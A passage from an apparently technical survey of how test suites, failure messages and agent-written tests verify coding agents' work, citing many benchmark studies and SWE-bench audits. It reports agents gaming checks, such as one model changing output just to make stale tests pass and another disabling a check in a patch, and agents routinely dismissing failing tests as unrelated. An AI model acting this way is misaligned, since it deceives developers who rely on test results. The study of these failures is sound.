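The simplest outside check is a message that something is wrong. In a further experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, an agent that missed a request was told only that verification had failed, and got one chance to repair the code before the next request. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gained the most, at 22 points. The three GPT models gained between 1 and 4 points, with intervals that include zero.

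The GPT models may have gained so little because each repair took place in a new conversation. In an earlier version of the experiment, the agent kept one conversation for the whole chain, so it could still see how it had written the code. The same kind of message then raised completion by about 15 points for GPT-5.6 and 16 for GPT-6 Astra. This explanation is uncertain because the earlier version counted completion somewhat differently, and because Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 each gained about the same in both versions.

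In the single-conversation version, the next request also failed less often after a successful repair (3% to 12% of cases) than after a failed one (23% to 31%). The repaired mistakes may have been less serious, so a fairer comparison includes every miss, repaired or not. With all misses included, the message lowered the failure rate of the next request by 6 to 11 percentage points. Starting a new conversation on the same broken code, without the message, brought no improvement in the three models tested this way.

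Sending the message once with the names of the failing tests helped more than repeating the bare message after each failed repair. The researchers compared the two approaches on two of the models, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3.

| Feedback after a miss | Misses repaired, GPT-5.6 | Misses repaired, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare message, once | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Bare message, up to three times | 44.3% | 48.2% |
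| Bare message, up to eight times | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| Names of the failing tests, once | 46.4% | 46.8% |

Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three messages that said only that the work had been rejected. The names helped even more when each repair began in a new conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its misses after one message with names, but only 28.8% after up to four messages without them. A test's name usually describes the behaviour it checks, so the agent learns part of the missing requirement as well as where to look.

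With the bare message, agents also broke a working test in more chains, an increase of 3 to 9 percentage points for every model, and made 47 to 294 more model calls per chain. Naming the failing tests in the message led to larger edits and more broken tests. Claude Opus 5.5 broke a working test in 12.0% of repair rounds when the message named the tests and in 7.2% when it didn't. An agent that receives a failure message should therefore rerun the whole suite after its repair, not only the tests that failed.

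Cuadron and Gupta estimate that running the hidden tests cost about a tenth of a cent per check, while the model calls for one chain cost $9 to $22 on average. Their estimate does not include the work of writing and maintaining the tests.

Agents coped with occasional false failure messages. On a set of 100 chains, the researchers deliberately sent the failure message after some correct submissions. When one in ten correct submissions got a false alarm, agents completed at most 2 percentage points fewer chains than with a perfect check. When one in two did, most of the check's benefit was gone. At that rate, GPT-5.6 completed 47% of the chains, compared with 60% under a perfect check and 44% with no check. Agents that kept their conversation broke correct code after fewer than 2% of false alarms. Agents that started a new conversation for each repair broke it after 3.5% to 11.4% of them,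 depending on the model and how frequent false alarms were.

These results suggest how a model reviewer would perform in place of the hidden tests, although nobody has run that experiment. The strict reviewers wrongly flagged about half of the correct code and would also have missed 40% to 55% of the mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate reviewer, rejected only 8% of correct implementations, which agents could probably tolerate, but it caught just 23% of the wrong ones. About 9% of the submissions in the main experiment contained a new failure. At that rate, for every 100 submissions, Opus 5.5 would flag about two wrong ones and seven correct ones.

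### A verdict on a whole program

In *BackendForge*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent pass-or-fail feedback on larger tasks. The agent has to write a complete backend service (the part of an application that runs on a server) from a written specification. The 56 tasks have an average of about 140 hidden tests each, and the service must pass every test for its task.

DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 2 of the 56 tasks without feedback. With a tool that ran the hidden tests on request, it solved the same two and five more. The tool reported only a pass or a fail, and whether a failure occurred while building, starting or testing the service. A fail could come from any of the 140 or so tests, which may be why the model sometimes gave up. On one task, after its ninth failure, it wrote that it had done everything it could think of and submitted the service anyway.

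This result comes from one model, and the feedback came from the same tests that decided its score. An ordinary project's suite would be less useful because it would not match the final grading so closely. Guo and colleagues began their benchmark with 7,250 tests and later added 640 for behaviour that the specifications already required. Claude Opus 4.7 passed all the original tests in 58.9% of tasks, but all the final ones in only 17.9%. If its feedback had come from the original suite, many services that were still wrong would have passed.

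### Predicting test results without running them

Running a project's tests requires installing its dependencies and isolating it from other systems. This is expensive for developers training a model on many projects, so researchers have asked how much an agent can tell about code just by reading it.

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, gave an agent two patches for the same bug and asked whether both would pass and fail the same tests. The agent could search the project and read the tests, but not run the project's code. On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 78.2% of the time.

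The agent's accuracy rose to 88.8% when it had to fill in a form stating what each patch changes, what each test will do under each patch and why, and what conclusion follows. For one bug in Django, a framework for building websites, both patches were meant to write a year as two digits. One of them called `format()`, normally Python's built-in function for formatting values, and without the form the agent judged the patches equivalent. With the form, it looked up the name and found that the file defined its own `format()`, which takes a date and crashes when given a number. The agent took an average of 28 steps with the form, compared with 10 without it.

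In a second experiment, the agent compared 200 patches by another agent, half of them correct, with the developers' fixes. With the form, Opus 4.5 predicted the outcome correctly 93.0% of the time. A simple measure of text similarity was right 73% of the time. The bugs come from SWE-bench, so the model may have seen some of the fixes in training.

The agent that Ugare and Chandra tested was 93% accurate, while the reviewers in BOBA-Bench were only 53% accurate, even though they were newer models and could run the code. The main difference is probably the information they had. Ugare and Chandra's agent could not run the project, but it could read both the tests and a correct solution, so it already had an oracle and only needed to predict how the code would behave. The BOBA-Bench reviewers could execute anything but had to work out the expected results themselves. This suggests that knowing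 the right answer matters more than being able to run the program. However, the samples also differ. In BOBA-Bench, each wrong implementation came with a correct one for the same request, so reviewers could not use the request's difficulty as a clue.

Reading therefore replaced running the tests, but somebody still had to write them. Reading is also less reliable than running them. In about half of the 19 errors on the difficult pairs, the agent judged two patches equivalent although only one passed. In the experiment with the developers' fixes, the agent sometimes didn't trace the code completely, guessed what an outside library does from its function names, or noticed a difference and wrongly dismissed it. Running the tests would have settled each of these cases, so there is little reason to predict a suite's results when it can be run.

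Other work tries to make the reasoning itself easier to check. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) turns an agent's reasoning steps into formal statements and verifies them. It confirmed the agent's reasoning in 13 of 20 cases involving variables that a program might use before giving them a value. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) lets a model gather evidence but applies fixed rules to decide whether the evidence supports a verdict. Both approaches rely less on a model's confidence in its own conclusion.

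### When reasoning adds to tests

Reasoning is most clearly useful after a test has failed, because the failure proves that something is wrong but the agent still has to work out why. The human explanations that raised GPT-4's repair rate supplied that reason. Ugare and Chandra also gave agents a failing test from a Java project, without an error message, and asked which lines were faulty. With the form, the share of bugs for which the agent's five best guesses covered all the faulty lines rose by 5 to 12 percentage points.

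An agent also needs judgement when a test is out of date. In one BOBA-Bench chain, Claude Fable 5 noticed that two of the project's tests were failing because they still expected a colon in the program's output, although an earlier request had specified a format without one. The agent correctly judged that the failures predated its task and were outside its scope. It then added the colon anyway to make every test pass, which broke behaviour that two earlier requests had established. The other nine models got this request right on their first attempt.

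Finally, a careful reviewer can find mistakes on inputs that no test covers. A reviewer who knows that the shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 or more could notice that `total > 50` is wrong, even though both of the shop's tests pass, and could confirm it by running the function at 50. Without knowing that rule, the reviewer would see a charge of 5 but couldn't tell whether it was a mistake.

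## Can an agent's own tests replace an independent suite?

Developers without a good test suite could ask the agent to write one. Agents do this readily, and their tests catch some mistakes. In experiments from 2026, however, changes that passed the agent's own tests were hardly more likely to be correct than changes in general. One reason is that an agent's misunderstandings end up in its tests as well as its code.

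### How code and test come to share a mistake

Self-tests can catch slips. For example, an agent may know that delivery is free on orders of 50 or more but type `total > 50` by accident. Its self-test at 50 expects a delivery fee of 0 but gets 5, so the test fails and the agent fixes the code. If the agent has misread the rule, however, it writes the same mistake into the test, and the test passes.

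Suppose that out of 100 changes, 20 contain a slip and another 20 a misreading, and that self-tests catch three-quarters of the slips and none of the misreadings. The agent repairs the 15 changes with caught slips, which reduces the number of wrong changes from 40 to 25. But all 100 changes now pass their self-tests, so a green result can't help anyone identify the 25 that are still wrong.

An agent's test can also pass because the agent copied the expected value from the function's output. The test then repeats any mistake in that output, even if the agent understood the request.

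In their survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) recommend recording separately who proposes a test's input, who determines the expected output, and what validates that output. Asking a model for several expected outputs and keeping the most common one does not replace validation because, as they note, the outputs may share the same misconception.

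A wrong self-test can also lead an agent to damage its code. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), a model wrote a security test that rewarded unsafe code by expecting ten bytes of content from a five-byte buffer. Of the 291 repairs the system kept because they did better on its own tests, 11 (3.8%) made the code do worse on the benchmark's tests. That figure leaves out code that was wrong from the start and stayed wrong.

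### Features built in stages

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent, measures how well agents check their own work over several stages. It uses 73 features from the histories of 53 open-source projects in four programming languages. Each feature has 2 to 10 stages, with an average of 3.6. In one feature, the agent first adds a command that starts a run, then one that also waits for the run to finish, and then support for files as input.

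For each stage, the agent receives the required behaviour, a list of acceptance criteria, and the exact names and error messages to use. It can write and run any tests, and it keeps the same conversation throughout. Hidden tests check every stage, and a further set checks the whole feature at the end, but the agent never sees the results.

The ten agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of cases and completed the whole feature in 28.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3%. For short features, the added chance of failing at each stage accounts for the drop. When all earlier stages had passed, agents passed the next one 70.1% of the time, so they should complete 0.627 × 0.701 ≈ 44% of two-stage features, and they completed 44.4%. The same calculation gives 15% for five stages, but agents completed only 1.5% of the features with five or more. The 1.5% is based on two successful runs,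 and the longer features may also have been harder.

Only 14 of the 525 runs with a failed stage ended with a working feature. Defects from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the failures at later stages. Agents were better at preserving the program's existing behaviour, which broke in only 3.3% of the runs where the finished feature passed its own tests.

### What green and red results were worth

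Agents ended 73.8% of stages with a passing self-test. Wang and colleagues compared these results with the hidden tests of the new behaviour.

| Hidden result of the previous stage | All stages that passed the hidden tests | Stages with green self-tests that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including first stages | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

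Knowing that the self-tests were green improves the estimate by only one or two percentage points in each row. The previous stage's hidden-test result is much more informative, but the agent doesn't have it. Of the stages whose self-tests ended red, 45.2% still passed the hidden tests. BOBA-Bench found a similarly small difference after agents ran the tests available to them.

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Three language models judged this from the run records, and a researcher who labelled a sample without seeing their answers agreed in 56 of 60 cases. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so noticing seems harder than repairing. The agents' own tests rarely rechecked earlier stages.

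More thorough testing helped somewhat. The agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion in 68.4% of stages, and 54.9% of those stages passed the hidden tests. When the checks exercised only some criteria, 42.1% of stages passed.

But 239 stages failed even though the checks exercised every criterion, the self-tests passed, and the previous stage, if any, had passed. In 54.4% of them, the agent had used wrong logic or misread the specification (Wang and colleagues didn't count the two separately), and in 24.3% it had missed a case or built only part of what the specification required. One of the researchers examined 60 failures of this kind to see whether the hidden tests had been unfair. The first expectation the code failed to meet was stated outright in a specification in 34 cases, followed from the specifications in 12, and followed from the original code in 14, so the agents had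 the information they needed.

Agents also gave little weight to failing tests. In 321 (87.5%) of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its change or already present before it. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but it did so in only 23 of those 321 cases.

Many of the dismissals may have been right, given how often these stages passed the hidden tests. Running the test on the starting code would not have settled every case either. At the third stage, the starting code already contains the agent's work from the first two, so a test may fail there because of the agent's own earlier mistake.

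### What agents' tests check

A test that doesn't compare anything with an expected value passes whenever the code runs without crashing. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) looked for such tests in 33,596 sets of changes that five coding agents submitted to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. They combined the edits to each test file and classified the 86,156 combined edits by the assertions the agent had added. In 80.2% of them, the agent added no assertions or only weak ones, such as a check that a result exists. Strong assertions include comparisons with an expected value and checks for a particular error.

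The 80.2% overstates the problem, because an agent may have made a small edit to a file that already contained strong assertions. Newly created files are a better guide. Among these, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The agents have changed considerably since mid-2025. However, the classification was automatic and checked only the form of an assertion, so a comparison with the wrong value still counted as strong.

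Some of the code in agents' test files prints values without checking them. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The five models that regularly wrote test files wrote more statements that print a value than assertions. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 such print statements and 5 assertions. A printed value can help an agent understand a program, but the agent must then rely on its own judgement to decide whether the value is right.

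Models that wrote test files more often did not solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also compared each model with itself under different instructions.

| Model | Instruction about new test files | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input text processed |
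|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write at least one | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write at least one | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of solved tasks is statistically significant. With the new instruction, GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved.

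Self-tests may still help despite the experiment's results. Both models that had to stop writing test files solved slightly fewer tasks, and the interval for Kimi K2 Thinking allows for a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. All four models could still run the project's existing tests and try out code from the command line, so the comparison covers only the effect of writing new test files. Chen and colleagues also ran each condition only once, with models from 2025.

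### Tests that protect a bug

A test whose expected value was copied from faulty code, such as `shipping(50) == 5`, passes on that code and fails once someone fixes the fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls such tests "fault-enforcing".

To measure how common such tests are, the researchers took 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They planted 60,780 small faults in the changed code, one at a time, and kept those that the project's own suite missed but that some test could detect. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote a test for each faulty version. It saw the code before and after the change, but not the correct version. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

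| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on faulty code, fails on correct code (fault-enforcing) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on faulty code, passes on correct code (reveals the fault) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The tests were thus between 3.5 and 6.5 times as likely to protect the fault as to reveal it. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The model wrote a test asserting that the call should raise an error.

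In practice the ratio could be worse, because test generators commonly accept only tests that pass on the current code and repair or discard the others. This removes every test that reveals a fault, while tests that assert faulty behavior are kept. Charoosaei and colleagues could count the fault-revealing tests only because they also kept tests that still failed after six attempts.

Later development seldom exposed the problem. The researchers put each fault and its test into later versions of the project and followed the pairs for a median of four to nine months, depending on the project. Between 83% and 91% of the tests still protected their fault at the end, and in nearly all other cases someone had rewritten the faulty code. Tests the developers added later would have caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

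The faults were artificial, and the model had to infer the intended behaviour from the code because it received no separate description. An agent usually also has the user's request. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that a description of the intended behaviour improved fault detection, but not enough to make the tests reliable. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) proposes generating tests from a specification instead of the code. When the code was correct, this worked about as well as generating them from the code.

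### Does it help to write the tests first?

In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes a failing test, adds just enough code to make it pass, cleans up the code, and repeats. An agent that works this way has no finished function to copy from when it writes the test, which should prevent some errors from appearing in both. It can still misread the request before writing the test, and then repeat that mistake in the code.

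*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a small trial in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three programs from scratch, several times each, with and without instructions to use test-driven development (TDD). Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the results without being told how Sonnet had produced them. In three of the five rounds, both programs written without TDD ranked above both written with it. In a round with improved TDD instructions, one TDD program came first and the other came last.

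This evidence is thin because three of the rounds compared new TDD programs with the same two non-TDD programs, and one model's judgment decided the ranking. Mutation scores, which don't depend on that judgment, showed no clear difference either. On the medium-sized task, they ranged from 77% to 90% with TDD and were 84% and 90% without it. The TDD runs processed 3 to 8.5 times as much text, although much of that was cheap rereading of the conversation.

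The tests the agents wrote are more informative than the rankings. In some TDD runs, the tests computed the expected answer by running the code under test again, so the comparison could never fail. One TDD program added a headcount to a sum of dollars, and a test required the wrong total. Agents sometimes skipped the step where a new test has to fail, or wrote so much code in advance that the next test passed immediately.

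*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) reports a larger trial on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model. The model solved 31% of the tasks with or without instructions to use test-driven development (TDD). Its changes broke 9.94% of the tests of existing behaviour with the TDD instructions and 6.08% without them.

A few very bad changes produced most of the increase in broken tests. Three changes account for 603 of the 799 tests broken with TDD instructions, and one change accounts for 322 of the 562 broken without them. The share of changes that broke at least one test was similar, at 33.3% with the instructions and 30.2% without. The trial therefore shows no benefit from the instructions and only weak evidence of harm.

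Alonso and colleagues also gave the agent a file showing which existing tests its change might affect. With the file, only 1.82% of the tests broke. A third of the changes still broke at least one test, so the file mostly reduced how many tests each change broke. The agent also solved slightly fewer tasks (29%), partly because it more often submitted no change.

Test-driven work has produced clear gains elsewhere. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), agents build web applications from written requirements. In one set-up, two versions of a test-driven process raised accuracy from 67.8% to 83.3% and 84.6%. A different model, Qwen3.5, showed no consistent gain when it both wrote the application and interpreted the test failures. Because it misinterpreted failures, it made unnecessary repairs and used up its attempts before it reached the real defects.

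These results are hard to compare because a test written in advance also gives the model more information about the task. Liang and colleagues point out that an improvement may come from that information rather than the order of work. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, tried to isolate the cause by holding constant the model that writes the tests, the number of tests and the repair procedure. They attribute the gain to basing the tests on a specification. If they are right, telling an agent to write its tests first will help mainly when it leads the agent to take the expected values from the request, and there are simpler ways to ask for that.

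### What self-tests are good for

An agent's own tests are most useful when something outside the agent supplies part of the answer, as a bug report does by establishing that the current behaviour is wrong. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a short test that reproduces the reported bug and run it on the code with and without the proposed fix. A fail-to-pass result shows that the fix changed the behaviour in question. If the test passes both times, it never triggered the bug, and the system ignores it.

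A search over several possible fixes solved 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with this comparison and 47.4% without it. When the agent instead reviewed its own change up to three times, running tests and revising as it saw fit, it solved 36.8%, slightly less than the 37.8% it solved in a single attempt with no review. Most reviews changed nothing. A reproduction test still can't show that the fix is right for other inputs, or that the agent has understood the correct behavior.

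Models can also learn to write better tests. Mohsin and colleagues rewarded a model for writing tests that rejected versions of the code known to be wrong. Before training, the model's median test contained no assertions, and its tests accepted 30% of wrong fixes. After training, the median test had 11 assertions, and the tests accepted 12.6% of wrong fixes. They also accepted more of the correct fixes (80%, up from 68%), so the tests had not simply become stricter.

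A failing self-test is often worth investigating, even though agents tend to explain it away. The system in *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) keeps a failing test if it classifies the code as the likely cause. Two of the researchers reviewed 167 such tests and confirmed that 154 had exposed a real bug. That share is much higher than among the failing results in FEATUREARC, probably because the system had already filtered out failures that it attributed to the test.

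Generated tests can find errors that a human-written suite misses. Holloway, Wang and colleagues had models write property-based tests, which state a rule and check it on many inputs (*Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*). For the shop, one rule might be that delivery is free on every order of 50 or more. Depending on the set-up, between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests failed a property-based test. A failure could also mean the model got the rule wrong, so someone still has to check the rule against the specification.

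Self-tests can also preserve behaviour that is already correct. Before reorganising the delivery function, an agent could record what the function charges for orders of 20, 50 and 80, then check afterwards that the charges are the same. The agent doesn't need to know the shop's rules to do this. But the record will also preserve any bug that already affects those charges.

A person can prevent this by checking the expected values before the tests join the suite. The shop's owner may not notice the mistake in `total > 50` in a long file of code, but is much more likely to object to a line that sets the delivery charge at 5 for an order of exactly 50. Once the owner has corrected that value and the agent can no longer change it on its own, the test meets the conditions for an authoritative test, even though an agent wrote it.

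## What does a pass prove when coverage is thin?

Even a trustworthy test suite checks only some inputs, so it accepts some wrong changes. How much a pass proves depends on how often it does so and how often the agent's changes are correct. Audits of SWE-bench from 2025 and 2026 imply that its tests accept between 10% and 36% of the wrong changes that agents submit. At those rates, most accepted changes are correct, but a series of twenty will probably include at least one that is wrong. A pass is also poor evidence that a change is well documented or fits the rest of the project, because functional tests rarely check either.

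### From a pass to a probability

Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, 60 of them correct. All 60 pass the test suite, but so do 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 72 changes that pass, 60 (83%) are correct.

The same calculation works for any agent and suite. Let *p* be the share of changes that are correct, *s* the chance that a correct change passes, and *f* the false-pass rate, which is the chance that a wrong change passes. A share *ps* of all changes is then correct and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and passes. The share of accepted changes that are correct is therefore:

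*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the example, *p* is 0.6, *s* is 1 and *f* is 0.3. A stricter suite with an *f* of 0.05 would accept 2 of the 40 wrong changes, so 60 of the 62 accepted changes (97%) would be correct.

The difference between 83% and 97% grows over a series of changes. The chance that twenty accepted changes are all correct is 0.833²⁰ ≈ 3% with the weaker suite and 0.968²⁰ ≈ 52% with the stricter one.

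Both figures assume that an agent's mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, since in BOBA-Bench a request was more likely to fail after a miss. If mistakes cluster, more series of twenty changes will be free of them than the formula predicts, and the remaining series will contain more mistakes. Clustering doesn't change the average number of wrong changes in twenty, which is 3.3 with the weaker suite and 0.6 with the stricter one.

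The formula can also be written in terms of odds. Before the tests run, the odds that a change is correct are *p* to (1 − *p*), and a pass multiplies them by *s*/*f*. In the first example, the odds rise from 1.5:1 to 5:1. If *s* and *f* are equal, a pass carries no information. Passes on the agents' own tests in FEATUREARC carried almost none, with an *s*/*f* of about 1.1.

| Changes correct before testing (*p*) | False-pass rate (*f*) | Accepted changes that are correct | Chance that 20 accepted changes are all correct |
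|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.30 | 83% | 3% |
| 60% | 0.05 | 97% | 52% |
| 90% | 0.30 | 97% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 2% | practically zero |

A better agent can thus make up for a weaker suite. An agent that is right 90% of the time gives the same result with the weak suite as one that is right 60% of the time does with the strict suite.

The last row describes a program that searches a large set of possible edits, almost all of them wrong. Some repair tools worked this way before language models. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews Long and Rinard's analysis of two such tools, SPR and Prophet. Among the edits these tools could try, wrong ones that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When almost every edit tested is wrong, a pass is weak evidence of correctness, even from a fairly strict suite.

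### Trying again until the suite passes

An agent whose change fails can try again. If each attempt starts fresh, with no feedback from the last one, every attempt has the same chance *ps* of producing a correct change that passes and the same chance (1 − *p*)*f* of producing a wrong change that passes. The odds that a passing change is correct are therefore *ps* to (1 − *p*)*f*, however many attempts it took. Retrying gets more tasks accepted, but the share of accepted changes that are correct stays at 83%.

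That result assumes all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent has 50 easy tasks, which it gets right 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it gets right 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, and *f* is still 0.3.

| | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Not accepted | Accepted changes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one attempt | 60.0 | 12.0 | 28.0 | 83% |
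| After unlimited attempts | 77.8 | 22.2 | 0 | 78% |

Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so nearly all retries go to hard tasks, where a pass is more likely to be false. Retrying adds about 18 correct changes and 10 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong change does less than about 1.75 times as much harm as a correct change does good.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this effect in real models. The models wrote programs, usually at least 200 per task, for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The researchers accepted the first program for each task that passed the benchmark's tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy exercises within a few tries, leaving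 the harder ones for later attempts. The share rose steeply for some models and gradually for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

They also calculated the best number of attempts, ignoring the compute used. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they compared. When the harm was great enough, it was best to make no attempts.

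A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were false passes, as the formula predicts for a lower *p* even if *f* stays the same. As a result, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they tried. These models are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on which model is used.

It depends on the attempts being independent. An agent that reads the error message and fixes the fault is more likely to be right the next time, so its *p* rises. The message may also help it pass the test without solving the problem, which raises *f*. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 bug reports in which models revised their patches against tests that another system had generated. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches that passed these tests rose from 229 to 251, but the number that passed them and failed the benchmark's hidden tests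 rose from 50 to 64. The revisions therefore added a net 8 correct patches and 14 wrong ones. For GPT-4o, they added a net 9 correct patches and 13 wrong ones. Most of the additional passes were false, although the overall share of false passes rose only slightly, from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o.

### Measuring false passes

Researchers measure false passes by running more thorough tests on programs that passed a benchmark's own tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, the source of the larger HumanEval test set that Stroebl and colleagues used. A language model proposed inputs, a program varied them to make many more, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), this gave HumanEval 81 times as many tests and lowered models' pass rates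 by 13.6% to 15.3% on average. A selection 47 times smaller was about as effective, so most of the extra tests were redundant.

SWE-bench is harder to audit because its tasks come from large projects. An early attempt, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), classified one GPT-4-based agent's passing patches on SWE-bench Verified. It found 12.5% of them incorrect and another 9.8% incomplete.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests and compared each agent's patch with the developers' fix. In one task, a function that fits a curve to points (*x*, *y*) had to handle missing values. The original test used data with values missing from both *x* and *y*. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed when a value was missing only from *x*.

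Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with tests this thin across SWE-bench Verified and the smaller SWE-bench Lite. The program that reads the test logs also sometimes misread them, for example when a test's name and result were on different lines. Correcting the log reader alone exposed 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified. Across the two benchmarks, 345 wrong patches had passed because of thin tests or misread logs.

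Another weakness is that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers edited as part of their fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran all of the developers' tests on 877 patches that had passed, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. A project that runs its whole suite after every change would have caught these failures.

The researchers then generated tests to expose differences in behavior between an agent's patch and the developers' fix, and found differences for 29.6% of the patches. One of these patches addressed a bug in a mathematics library, which wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates, but only in a mode that leaves expressions unevaluated. The developers corrected the check, but the agent disabled it in that mode, so the library also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

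But a patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 such patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because the bug report was unclear about what should happen. From the 22 they judged wrong, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

### Stronger tests in 2026

Two audits from 2026 look for gaps in test suites by running the tests on deliberately wrong versions of the developers' fix. One of the audits does this only after adding other generated tests. If a wrong version passes, the tests have a gap, and a language model can write a test to close it. This works even if no agent has made that mistake yet.

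Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe to Generate* that at least one wrong version passed the task's tests in 77% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A language model helped decide which versions counted as wrong, so some may have been harmless. The evidence is firmer for 211 tasks (42%), where the researchers obtained a test that the developers' fix passes and a wrong version fails. They discarded tests that failed when they rewrote the fix without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables.

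With the new tests, the scores of ten leading agents fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. The researchers examined 66 of the newly rejected patches and found at most one that might have been a valid alternative. One rejected patch changed the format that a function in Django, the web framework, uses to write special characters, but did not update a second function that reads that format to build links. The developers' test checked only the first function.

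The tests in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rejected a larger share, 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the developers' test used only text passwords, and 25 patches passed although they could not handle a password stored as a number.

These audits report the share of *accepted* patches that were wrong. The false-pass rate *f* is the share of *wrong* patches that the tests accepted, and it is higher because most patches are correct. You can calculate *f* from the published counts by treating every patch that failed any test as wrong and every other patch as correct.

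| Audit | Additional tests | Accepted patches that then failed | Implied false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The rest of the developers' tests | 68 of 877 (7.8%) | 10% |
| Li and colleagues | Generated tests, ten agents | 329 of 3,851 (8.5%) | 22% |
| *SWE-ABS* | Generated tests, thirty agents | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) | 36% |

An *f* of 0.3, as in the worked example, is therefore realistic for SWE-bench. The true rate could be higher than these estimates, because the stronger tests also miss mistakes. When Li and colleagues ran UTBoost on the same ten agents, it rejected 129 patches. Their own tests had caught only 14 of those.

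The true rate could also be lower, because extra tests sometimes reject correct work. In 53 tasks, *SWE-ABS* found new tests that required details specific to the developers' fix, and it rewrote or removed them. If those 53 tasks keep only their original tests, the implied rate is 30%.

The rate also depends on who wrote the patches. An agent that runs a project's tests before submitting has already fixed the mistakes those tests detect, so the remaining mistakes are harder to catch. A team therefore can't assume a rate from SWE-bench applies to its own agent and test suite.

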